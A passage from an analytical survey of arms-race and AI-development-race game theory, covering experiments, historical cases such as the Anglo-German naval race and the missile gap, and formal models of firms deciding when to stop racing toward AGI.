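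The laboratory results partly support him. Benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and cooperative acts left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder. The narrow ranges above may be one reason. States that barely trust each other have little room for error in choosing a gesture, and they would need to agree roughly on how much was at stake.

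Yoder and Haynes describe their results as mixed evidence in a dispute in international relations. Offensive realists argue that states must assume the worst about each other, while more optimistic scholars think that peaceful states can usually signal their intentions. In the experiment, signals worked but did not end suspicion. Fear of a hidden hostile type led benign players to compete, which supports the first claim about arms races. The experiment had no types between benign and hostile, so it cannot test whether fear spreads through intermediate types.

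### Experimental races to build a technology

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a race completed by 340 online participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it.

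Unsafe development also earned more in each round, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. But a winner who had chosen it might suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In any single round, unsafe development is the dominant choice because it pays more and moves a player further whatever the rival does. All players faced the same payoffs and could see their rival's earlier choices and progress. The experiment therefore does not test the hidden-type argument, which requires uncertainty about whether a rival would prefer restraint.

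The incentives look different over a whole race. The table shows a player's expected payoff if both players stick to one choice for nine rounds, the average length of a race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, choosing between these two policies is a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other. But a player could also mix the two. Against a rival who always chose safety, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize with at most a 10 per cent risk of a setback. At the highest risk level, that is worth about 99, compared with 59 from mutual safety.

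After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at each of the higher levels. The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that participants would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect the choice.

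In the researchers' main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the rival had made one, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. These findings are exploratory, and the effect of the rival's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned in advance. If the effect is real, unsafe choices behave somewhat like strategic complements. But the players had seen their rival's moves, while governments in the arming game can only guess at them.

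In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same race (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent, while three of Google's Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent. Most models stuck to a narrow set of patterns, while humans varied widely.

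It is unclear how far such choices reflect an understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues audited another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Describing the same game differently also changed its choices. The payoffs were the same as in the human experiment, so unsafe play still dominated in each round, and this version does not test the hidden-type argument either.

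### What past races can test

Historical arms races have real stakes, but nobody can rerun them with different beliefs. Cases that seem to illustrate the model are easy to find, partly because historians write more about races that happened than about frightened governments that held back. A better test is how governments acted when their beliefs changed. A coordination type arms because it expects its rival to arm, so it should no longer want to arm if it learns that the rival isn't doing so. A government that keeps arming anyway must have another motive or a new fear. If a rival's build-up makes a government give up instead of building more, the two are probably not in a stag hunt.

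### Britain and Germany at sea

British officials before 1914 could not be sure what Germany wanted from its new fleet. In a memorandum of January 1907, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe wrote that Germany might be deliberately seeking dominance, or it might have no clear plan. He argued that Britain did not need to decide which was true, because either could threaten it and both called for the same precautions. A government in the arming game reasons similarly when it cannot identify its rival's type.

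German leaders also had some reason to fear a British attack. The historian Jonathan Steinberg wrote of a "Copenhagen complex", the fear that the Royal Navy would attack the German fleet without warning, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested such an attack to the king, but the British government did not adopt the idea.

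In 1909 many in Britain believed that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four or six that year, but partly because of this fear they eventually ordered eight. Churchill, who had wanted four, later wrote in *The World Crisis* that the Admiralty's fears for 1912 had not come true and that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts.

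This part of the race illustrates how fear can lead to arming, but Germany also had other motives. Admiral Tirpitz, who led its naval expansion from the late 1890s, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk fighting it. The historian Volker Berghahn argued that the fleet was also meant to strengthen the monarchy at home. In the arming game, the first aim would raise µ, the gain from superiority, and the second would lower c, the net cost of arming. Either would make Germany more like a hawk.

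Churchill's proposed naval holiday did little to settle whether Germany was ambitious or frightened. In March 1912 he suggested that if Germany did not build the three large ships it was expected to start in 1913, Britain would cancel five of its own. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. An ambitious Germany would have refused a pause that preserved Britain's lead, but a frightened Germany might also have refused, because the pause would have kept it weaker than Britain.

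Later events fit the stag hunt less well. Britain kept building, and Germany gave more priority to its army. In 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. If British building persuaded Germany that it could not win, then one side's arming discouraged the other's, as in a game of chicken. But Germany also needed money to match the French and Russian armies, so it may have scaled back its naval effort because of the arms race on land.

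### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. In a since-declassified National Intelligence Estimate from February 1960, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

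By September 1961, new intelligence, including satellite photographs, had led American intelligence agencies to lower their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 missile launchers. The true number was probably smaller, and the United States was ahead. Khrushchev had exaggerated his strength to hide his weakness, much as Saddam Hussein later kept his enemies uncertain about his weapons, but this gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

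Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they had little doubt that it was hostile. The contagion argument, by contrast, is about what a rival wants. The missile gap therefore shows that a mistaken belief about a rival's weapons can encourage arming, but not that a small chance of hostility can.

The missile gap allows a test of what happens when a fear proves false. The Kennedy administration learned in its first year that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States could not rule out a massive Soviet build-up, so it had insured itself by building first. He added that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

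McNamara's account is close to the logic of the arming game, because American fear of future Soviet choices persisted despite good news about existing Soviet weapons. But he was defending his own policy, and there were other pressures for a large force. The Air Force wanted many more missiles than he approved, and cutting the programme would have been politically damaging. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Either fear at being behind or a desire for superiority could explain that expansion.

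### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany, helped write it. Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first helped persuade scientists who disliked the idea of such a weapon to work on it. One was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who hoped an Allied bomb would deter Germany from using its own.

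Germany had a uranium project but never attempted one on the American scale. According to the historian Mark Walker, German officials concluded in 1942 that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists also thought they were ahead. When their British captors told a group of them in August 1945 that an American atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, several did not believe it at first.

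When the United States built the atomic bomb, everyone knew that Germany was an aggressor, so this was not a case of two peaceful governments misjudging each other. The Americans were uncertain about how far German scientists had got. The fear was also one-sided, since an American bomb was not a pressing concern for German leaders. The case shows that people can overcome their reluctance to build a terrible weapon if they expect a rival to build it. It doesn't test the effect of fearing a hidden aggressor, or whether that fear spreads from hawks to milder types.

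The Americans also learned, before they had a working bomb, that they had been wrong about Germany's progress. In November 1944 an American scientific intelligence mission, Alsos, found German documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Rotblat left the project around the end of that year, when he learned that the Germans had given up. His decision matches the model's prediction for a coordination type that has lost its only reason to arm.

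Hardly anyone else left the Manhattan Project. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that many of his colleagues said they stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few because they worried about their careers. The government also had reasons to continue that did not depend on Germany. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Although fear of a German bomb can help explain the project's start, it can't explain why work continued after that fear had gone.

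## What changes when the race is to build a technology first

The arming game can also describe a race to build a powerful technology first. Racing replaces arming, and holding back replaces refraining. The prize for racing alone is µ, and the loss from coming second is d. The cost c becomes the developer's own estimate of the harm its racing risks, for instance through an accident or an AI system that escapes control.

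Suppose the prize is worth 10, coming second means a loss of 15, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100. If a developer thinks racing adds 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster, its expected loss from that added risk is 8.

| Estimate of the added risk | Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Dominant-strategy hawk | Always races |
| 10% to 15% | Coordination type | Races only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to race |
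| Above 15% | Dominant-strategy dove | Never races |

A player in this game may be a hawk because it is optimistic about safety rather than because it wants to dominate anyone. Its rival has as much reason to fear it in either case.

If developers' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, 20 per cent of developers are hawks and 70 per cent are doves. The earlier formula for even spreads then gives 22 per cent racing, so fear adds only two percentage points to the share that would race anyway. Fear adds much more when developers dread coming second but care little about coming first. If the prize were worth 1 and the loss from coming second were 45, only 2 per cent would be hawks, but 17 per cent would race.

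### When winning is worth the risk

Two developers that both put the added risk at 12 per cent are in a stag hunt. If the prize rises from 10 to 13, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each will race even if it knows its rival has stopped. They would still race if both published their risk estimates, so this race does not depend on hidden types or contagion.

Many claims about advanced AI imply a very large prize. With a prize of 50, a developer facing an idle rival would hold back only if it thought racing added more than 50 percentage points to the risk. If developers believe the prize is that large and the risk is moderate, fear of a rival isn't needed to explain why they race.

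### A disaster that harms both sides

A state in the arming game pays only for its own weapons, but in a technology race a disaster in one laboratory could harm everyone. If each racing developer adds a separate 12 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster when both race is about 23 per cent, so each expects to lose 23 instead of 12. The shared risk makes mutual restraint more valuable but gives neither developer much more reason to hold back, because one that held back alone would still face the risk its rival creates.

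The incentives change more if only the first system built can cause a disaster and it is equally dangerous whoever builds it. A developer whose rival is racing then adds nothing to the danger by joining in, and it avoids the loss of 15. Even one that puts the risk at 40 per cent will join. If p is the chance that the rival races, a developer gains from racing when

15p + (1 − p)(10 − c) > 0.

No doves remain, because every developer would race against a rival that was certain to race. With estimates again spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, fear of the hawks spreads until 40 per cent of developers race, but there is also an equilibrium in which everyone races. If the loss from coming second rises from 15 to 16, that becomes the only equilibrium. Sharing the disaster can therefore allow fear to spread to every developer, which doves would have prevented.

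If a rival is racing, the size of the disaster also doesn't affect a developer's choice, since the developer faces the same danger whether or not it races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In standard investment theory, a possible catastrophe makes waiting more valuable. In the paper's model, the fear of coming second outweighs this, and players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

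This result depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If a close rival makes the leader skip safety tests, joining the race could raise the risk by more than 15 percentage points, and a developer that expected such an increase would stay out.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that must divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

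An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and competition among four firms has pushed the risk to 25 per cent. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 100, or −2.5. But a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still face an expected loss of 25 if the others carried on at the same risk. If each firm is equally likely to win, staying in reduces its expected loss to about 19. With only two firms and a risk of 15 per cent, reaching AGI would be worth 10.5.

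Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, they make it more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Speed is then a strategic complement, as arming is in the 2004 game. But the firms can end up racing even if they have no doubts about each other's motives, because the prize and the shared catastrophe are enough to cause a race.

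### Two estimates of one danger

The 2004 theorem assumes that one side's cost reveals nothing about the other's. That assumption is hard to defend when the cost c is an estimate of a danger that both sides face. Two developers studying similar systems will see much of the same evidence, so one that finds the danger small should expect its rival to find it small too.

If the developers' estimates are almost perfectly correlated, the reasoning behind global games applies. In the original example, a developer then races if it estimates the risk at below 12.5 per cent, halfway between 10 and 15. The cutoff was 11.1 per cent when the estimates were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent. Correlation makes little difference here, though it would matter more if µ and d were further apart.

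A rival's estimate of the danger is also evidence about the danger. A developer that learns its rival has found a technology safe has some reason to think the technology safer than it had believed. This differs from an arms race, where learning that a rival finds missiles cheap doesn't change what a government's own missiles cost.

Suppose racing adds either 4 or 24 percentage points to the risk, with equal probability. Two developers each run a private test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what a developer should believe before and after they share their results.

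| Results | Estimate of the added risk | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Own test reassuring, rival's unknown | 8% | Hawk |
| Own test alarming, rival's unknown | 20% | Dove |
| Both reassuring | 5% | Hawk |
| One of each | 14% | Coordination type |
| Both alarming | 23% | Dove |

Sharing honest results can thus turn a hawk into a coordination type, or even show that both developers should stop. Sharing honest information about the price of missiles would do neither. But each developer gains if its rival holds back, so it has a motive to exaggerate its alarm. Aumann's objection to cheap talk therefore applies again.

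An alarmed developer that sees its rival racing may infer that the rival's test was reassuring, lower its own estimate of the risk from 20 to 14 per cent, and so prefer to race too. A rival's racing makes restraint more dangerous, as arming does in the arming game, but it also makes racing look safer.

More developers also mean more chances for someone to be wrongly reassured. If the danger is in fact high, the chance that at least one developer gets a reassuring result is 36 per cent with two developers and 67 per cent with five. A single misleading result could start a race that everyone would have avoided with better evidence.

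### How much safety a leader can afford

Developers choose whether to race and, if they do, how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the choice about care, which several later papers extend.

Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing. In a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster harms all teams equally.

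Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − g. Overtaking is then worth almost s − g to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will be content to lose only if the first is no larger than the second, which means

s ≤ g/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows it to be completely safe. A lead of 0.45 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90 per cent chance. A close race is dangerous even though the leader would rather be careful and both teams know exactly how large the lead is.

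*Racing to the precipice* reports that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports that teams create more danger when they know more about each other, a result it calls surprising. The next table shows the chance of disaster in the model with two teams and enmity of 0.9. Capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to the maximum shown.

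| Highest capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Knowing the rival's capability increases the danger in the second row but slightly reduces it in the first. Most of the danger comes from close races when capabilities are public, and from races between two weak teams when they are private, because each weak team expects to be behind and skimps on safety. Doubling the range of capabilities roughly halves the chance of a close race, but it cuts the chance that both teams fall below a given level to about a quarter of what it was.

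### Hidden capabilities

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each of its two states has a chance of winning that depends on the difference between their scores and on a number m, called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. The earlier model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

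They find that secrecy and ignorance have different effects. States are safest when they do not know their own capabilities, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. If each knows its own capability, making both public leads states that are far apart in capability to be more careful, because they see little to compete over, but it shows states that are close that a small cut in safety could win the race. In their main simulation, with capabilities ranging up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only if the decisiveness of the race, m, is above about 6. The finding about information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore holds only for fairly decisive races.

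Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, too, can cause a disaster. The danger rises with the loser's share of responsibility for safety, partly because each state relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

Their historical examples include the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the British and American governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required. The United States put far more money into building one, and later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941,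 which would have increased both secrecy and haste even if the physics had remained unclear.

They place South Africa's nuclear programme at the safe end of their scheme. It was secret and did not prompt rivals to start their own programmes. They contrast it with the space race, in which the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up its own satellite project. Each case illustrates one combination of secrecy and closeness, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of the other differences between South Africa and the superpowers.

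States in this model draw their capabilities independently, much as governments in the 2004 game draw their costs. But the hidden quality here is strength, and every state wants to win. A weak state takes risks because its odds are poor, so its behavior doesn't depend on fear of aggressors spreading from one type of state to the next. Openness can also make this kind of race more dangerous, because states may take more risks when they learn that a rival is almost level. In a stag hunt, by contrast, proof that a rival is peaceful can end the arms race.

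### Laggards that give up

Two armed states end up equally strong in the arming game, but a race to be first may have only one winner. If a developer has a chance q of beating a racing rival, joining the race gives it that chance of gaining the prize of 10 and avoiding the loss of 15. It therefore gains from racing if c is below 25q.

For an evenly matched pair, that limit is 12.5 per cent. A laggard with a one in five chance of winning should race against a racing rival only if it puts the added risk below 5 per cent. If the leader stops, the laggard should race if it puts the risk below 10 per cent. A laggard that puts the risk at 7 per cent will therefore stop if the leader races and race if the leader stops, like an opportunist in a game of chicken.

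Suppose its leader has a four in five chance of winning and puts the risk at 18 per cent. The leader wants to hold back if the laggard has given up, but would rather race than let the laggard win unopposed. The laggard wants to do the opposite of whatever the leader does, so no predictable pair of choices is stable. In equilibrium the leader races 60 per cent of the time and the laggard 80 per cent. This resembles Fearon's contest between a greedy state and a security seeker, in which both states also had to be unpredictable.

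It is uncertain whether real laggards give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that faces only a moderately hostile competitor, or that is not very capable, holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In the laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who fell behind tended to take more risks.

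Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may also delay entry to learn from rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

### Three diagnoses of the AI race

Writers on AI disagree about which of these games the developers and governments are playing. The table lists three diagnoses and the factual claim each depends on.

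| Diagnosis | Factual premise | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing pays even if everyone else holds back | Rules or liability that change what racing pays |
| Trust dilemma | Even a likely winner would do better if nobody raced | Proof that others are holding back |
| Misjudged balance of power | Rivals cannot reliably tell how strong AI has made each other | Restraint that avoids alarming a rival, and cooperation on safety |

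*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes incentives of the first kind. It argues that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, because checking takes human time. A firm that deploys unchecked AI keeps the savings, while others bear much of the risk. Deployment can then be rational for each firm whatever its competitors do, even though the accumulated errors may harm them all. The proposed remedies include making firms liable for rare but severe harms and treating the means of checking AI as a public good.

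The second diagnosis, by Katzke and Futerman, concerns states racing to build superintelligence. They assess the case for an American race using that case's own assumptions. In the arming game, the dangers they see in such a race (war, loss of control and concentrated power) raise c above µ. The military advantage at stake also raises d, because a state that lost the race might not survive.

The conclusion depends on two strong assumptions: superintelligence must bring a sudden jump in military power, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states act mainly to protect themselves, not to expand. That assumption keeps µ low. It also removes the doubt that starts the contagion, since a state that knew its rival cared only about survival would have no reason to fear that it was a hawk. Someone who thinks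 a rival might be expansionist could accept the rest of their argument and still want to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the fear of losing control of AI but put more weight on mistakes about relative strength. AI capabilities are harder to compare than missiles and aircraft, which can be counted, because tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states might each enter a war expecting to win, or one might attack because it believed the other was about to gain a permanent lead. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts doubt AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

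This third danger can arise under either of the first two diagnoses, since states can misjudge their strength whether they would gain from racing alone or would prefer that both sides stop. But the remedies may conflict, because a display of strength meant to correct a rival's mistake could also reveal that the race is close.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if developers would still find racing worth the risk when certain that their rivals had stopped, and a trust dilemma if they would not. In the arming game, this depends on whether c is below µ. The answer depends on estimates of both the danger and the prize, so *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own, including the probability of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium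 on superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the usual case for racing, one of which is that some other actor is racing or is likely to. A dominant-strategy hawk, who would race whatever the rival did, would not need that assumption. People who rely on it seem to be reasoning like coordination types, who race only if they expect the rival to. If they are mistaken about the rival, their own racing may lead it to race. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

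Public calls for regulation are less informative about which game firms are playing. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a firm would want binding rules in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if it doubted its rivals. A promise to slow down if others do is no better as evidence, because it is cheap talk.

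Observers would learn more from how a developer responded to a rival that had visibly slowed down. Most of the models above cannot represent that response, because each developer chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead adjust their speed continuously as they watch each other.

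## Whether developers stop when they can watch and trust each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard. In their model, each firm decides when to stop developing its technology and can respond when its rival stops.

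### How far rational firms go

Two firms start with the same technology and advance at the same steady speed. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Progress by the leading firm also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms stop advancing, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. A firm that stops cannot restart, and both firms know how the risk grows.

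If two firms are level and one goes a little further while the other stands still, its profits grow, but it might lose them all. As the firms progress, that risk eventually outweighs the growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this point if each sees at once when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice, will also find further progress not worth the risk, and will stop too. But at least one firm always goes at least as far as it would have gone if its rival had made no progress.

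The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, treating their unit of time as a year. Progress increases the prize firms compete for by 30 per cent a year, and a firm that gets ahead also wins a larger share of it. The rate of disaster starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year, continuously compounded.

| Where the leading firm stops | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
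|---|---|---|
| If the firms could bind themselves to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit when they compete | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit when they compete | 3.5 | 78% |

Competing firms pursue a larger share, which firms that had to move together would ignore because neither could get one. If the competing firms can observe each other perfectly, the race does end, but late. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms go all the way to the upper limit.

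The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If existing technology stays dangerous, firms compare the growth of their profits with the growth of the risk, and the level of the risk matters much less. In the example, the upper limit then disappears. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms that already face a severe risk have little future profit to protect.

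### How soon a rival notices

In the next version of the model, a company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the company that has stopped falls behind and still faces the risk its rival creates.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 per cent a year, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. The technology is already so dangerous that racing has a 63 per cent chance of causing disaster within a year. If both firms stopped at once, each would get 3.33 times its current annual profit. If both raced until disaster, each would get 0.95 times that profit. The table shows what a firm gets by stopping first if its rival will stop when it finds out.

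| Average delay before the rival notices | Payoff from stopping first |
|---|---|
| It never notices | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 0.81 |
| 5 years | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 1.30 |
| 6 months | 2.16 |
| 1 month | 3.03 |

If the average delay is longer than five years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although both firms would rather stop. If it is shorter, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium. This threshold is higher when the technology is more dangerous. If the rate of disaster doubled, it would rise to nearly 12 years.

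Each firm would still like the other to stop first. With an average delay of six months, the first to stop gets 2.16 and the second gets 2.74, because the second advances alone for a while. Either may therefore hold out. With a delay of one month, the second gets only 0.18 more than the first, while each extra month in which both race lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.21, so holding out for long makes no sense. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that when news travels fast enough, firms overshoot the upper limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

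### A rival that might never stop

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type they call "crazy", which never stops and so behaves like a dominant-strategy hawk. They measure trust by the odds that a firm is rational, meaning the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it isn't. A 90 per cent chance gives odds of 9.

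A rational firm can stop first and gamble that its rival is also rational and will follow. Or both can stop on a date they both expect. Neither then has to stop first, but each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped.

In the example with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms believe the chance that a rival is rational is below 19 per cent. Between 19 and 47 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Above 47 per cent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rational rivals would otherwise keep racing, so endless races between rational firms become unlikely in every equilibrium.

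To state how unlikely, write ℓ for the odds that a firm is rational and ℓ̄ for those odds at the upper threshold, which are 0.88 here. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most

(ℓ̄/ℓ)².

| Chance that a rival is rational | Odds | Most often that two rational firms race forever |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 78% |
| 75% | 3 | 8.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.2% |

The limit falls with the square of the odds, so doubling the odds divides it by four. The limit is a square because the race continues only if both firms hold out. If one rational firm would hold out forever with a probability above ℓ̄/ℓ, the other knows that a rival still racing is likely enough to be a rational one that would follow if it stopped. The other firm then gains by stopping first, so it will not hold out forever. Otherwise, neither firm's probability exceeds ℓ̄/ℓ, and the chance that both hold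 out is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)².

This result applies only when both firms are rational. If each firm is 90 per cent likely to be rational, 19 per cent of pairs include at least one irrational firm, which never stops racing and so causes disaster whatever the other firm does.

Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. Suppose firms think their rivals are only 20 per cent likely to be rational. With an average delay of two years, rational firms can stop together. If the delay falls to one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because firms lose less by waiting for proof and no firm will stop without it. If it falls to three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms stop at least 43 per cent of the time.

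### Why a small doubt does not spread

In the 2004 model, a tiny chance of meeting a hawk can lead every government to arm. In this model, two rational firms will almost certainly stop even when each faces a 1 per cent chance that its rival never will. The proofs suggest two reasons for the difference.

One is that all rational firms have the same payoffs, so there are no intermediate types for fear to spread through. The earlier example, where costs were either 0.03 or 0.4, also had no intermediate types.

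The other reason would still apply if there were more types. A firm considering stopping first only needs to know how its rival will respond. A rational rival will stop too, however afraid it was of the firm and whatever it thought the firm believed about it. The first stop is final, so it proves that the firm is not the type that never stops, and further progress against a firm that has stopped is not worth the risk. Governments in the arming game, by contrast, choose at the same time, so each has to guess how frightened the other is.

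One can check this by adding a firm that is almost a hawk. Suppose it believes that racing brings disaster at a rate just above 50 per cent a year, the rate at which its own progress raises its profits. In the arming game, the equivalent is a government with a cost just above µ, which would arm at the slightest doubt. With an average delay of one month, this firm would still stop first if it thought its rival at least 40 per cent likely to follow. It can accept that much doubt because stopping the race also protects it from its rival's progress. With a delay of two years, it would never stop first but would still follow, which is all a more cautious rival needs to know about it.

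The argument requires that rivals can see when a firm stops and that the firm cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the upper limit would no longer hold. Threats to resume could prolong the race or make both firms stop earlier. A firm that intended to resume could also pause to lull its rival, so a pause would be weaker evidence of the firm's type.

### Keeping pace with safety research

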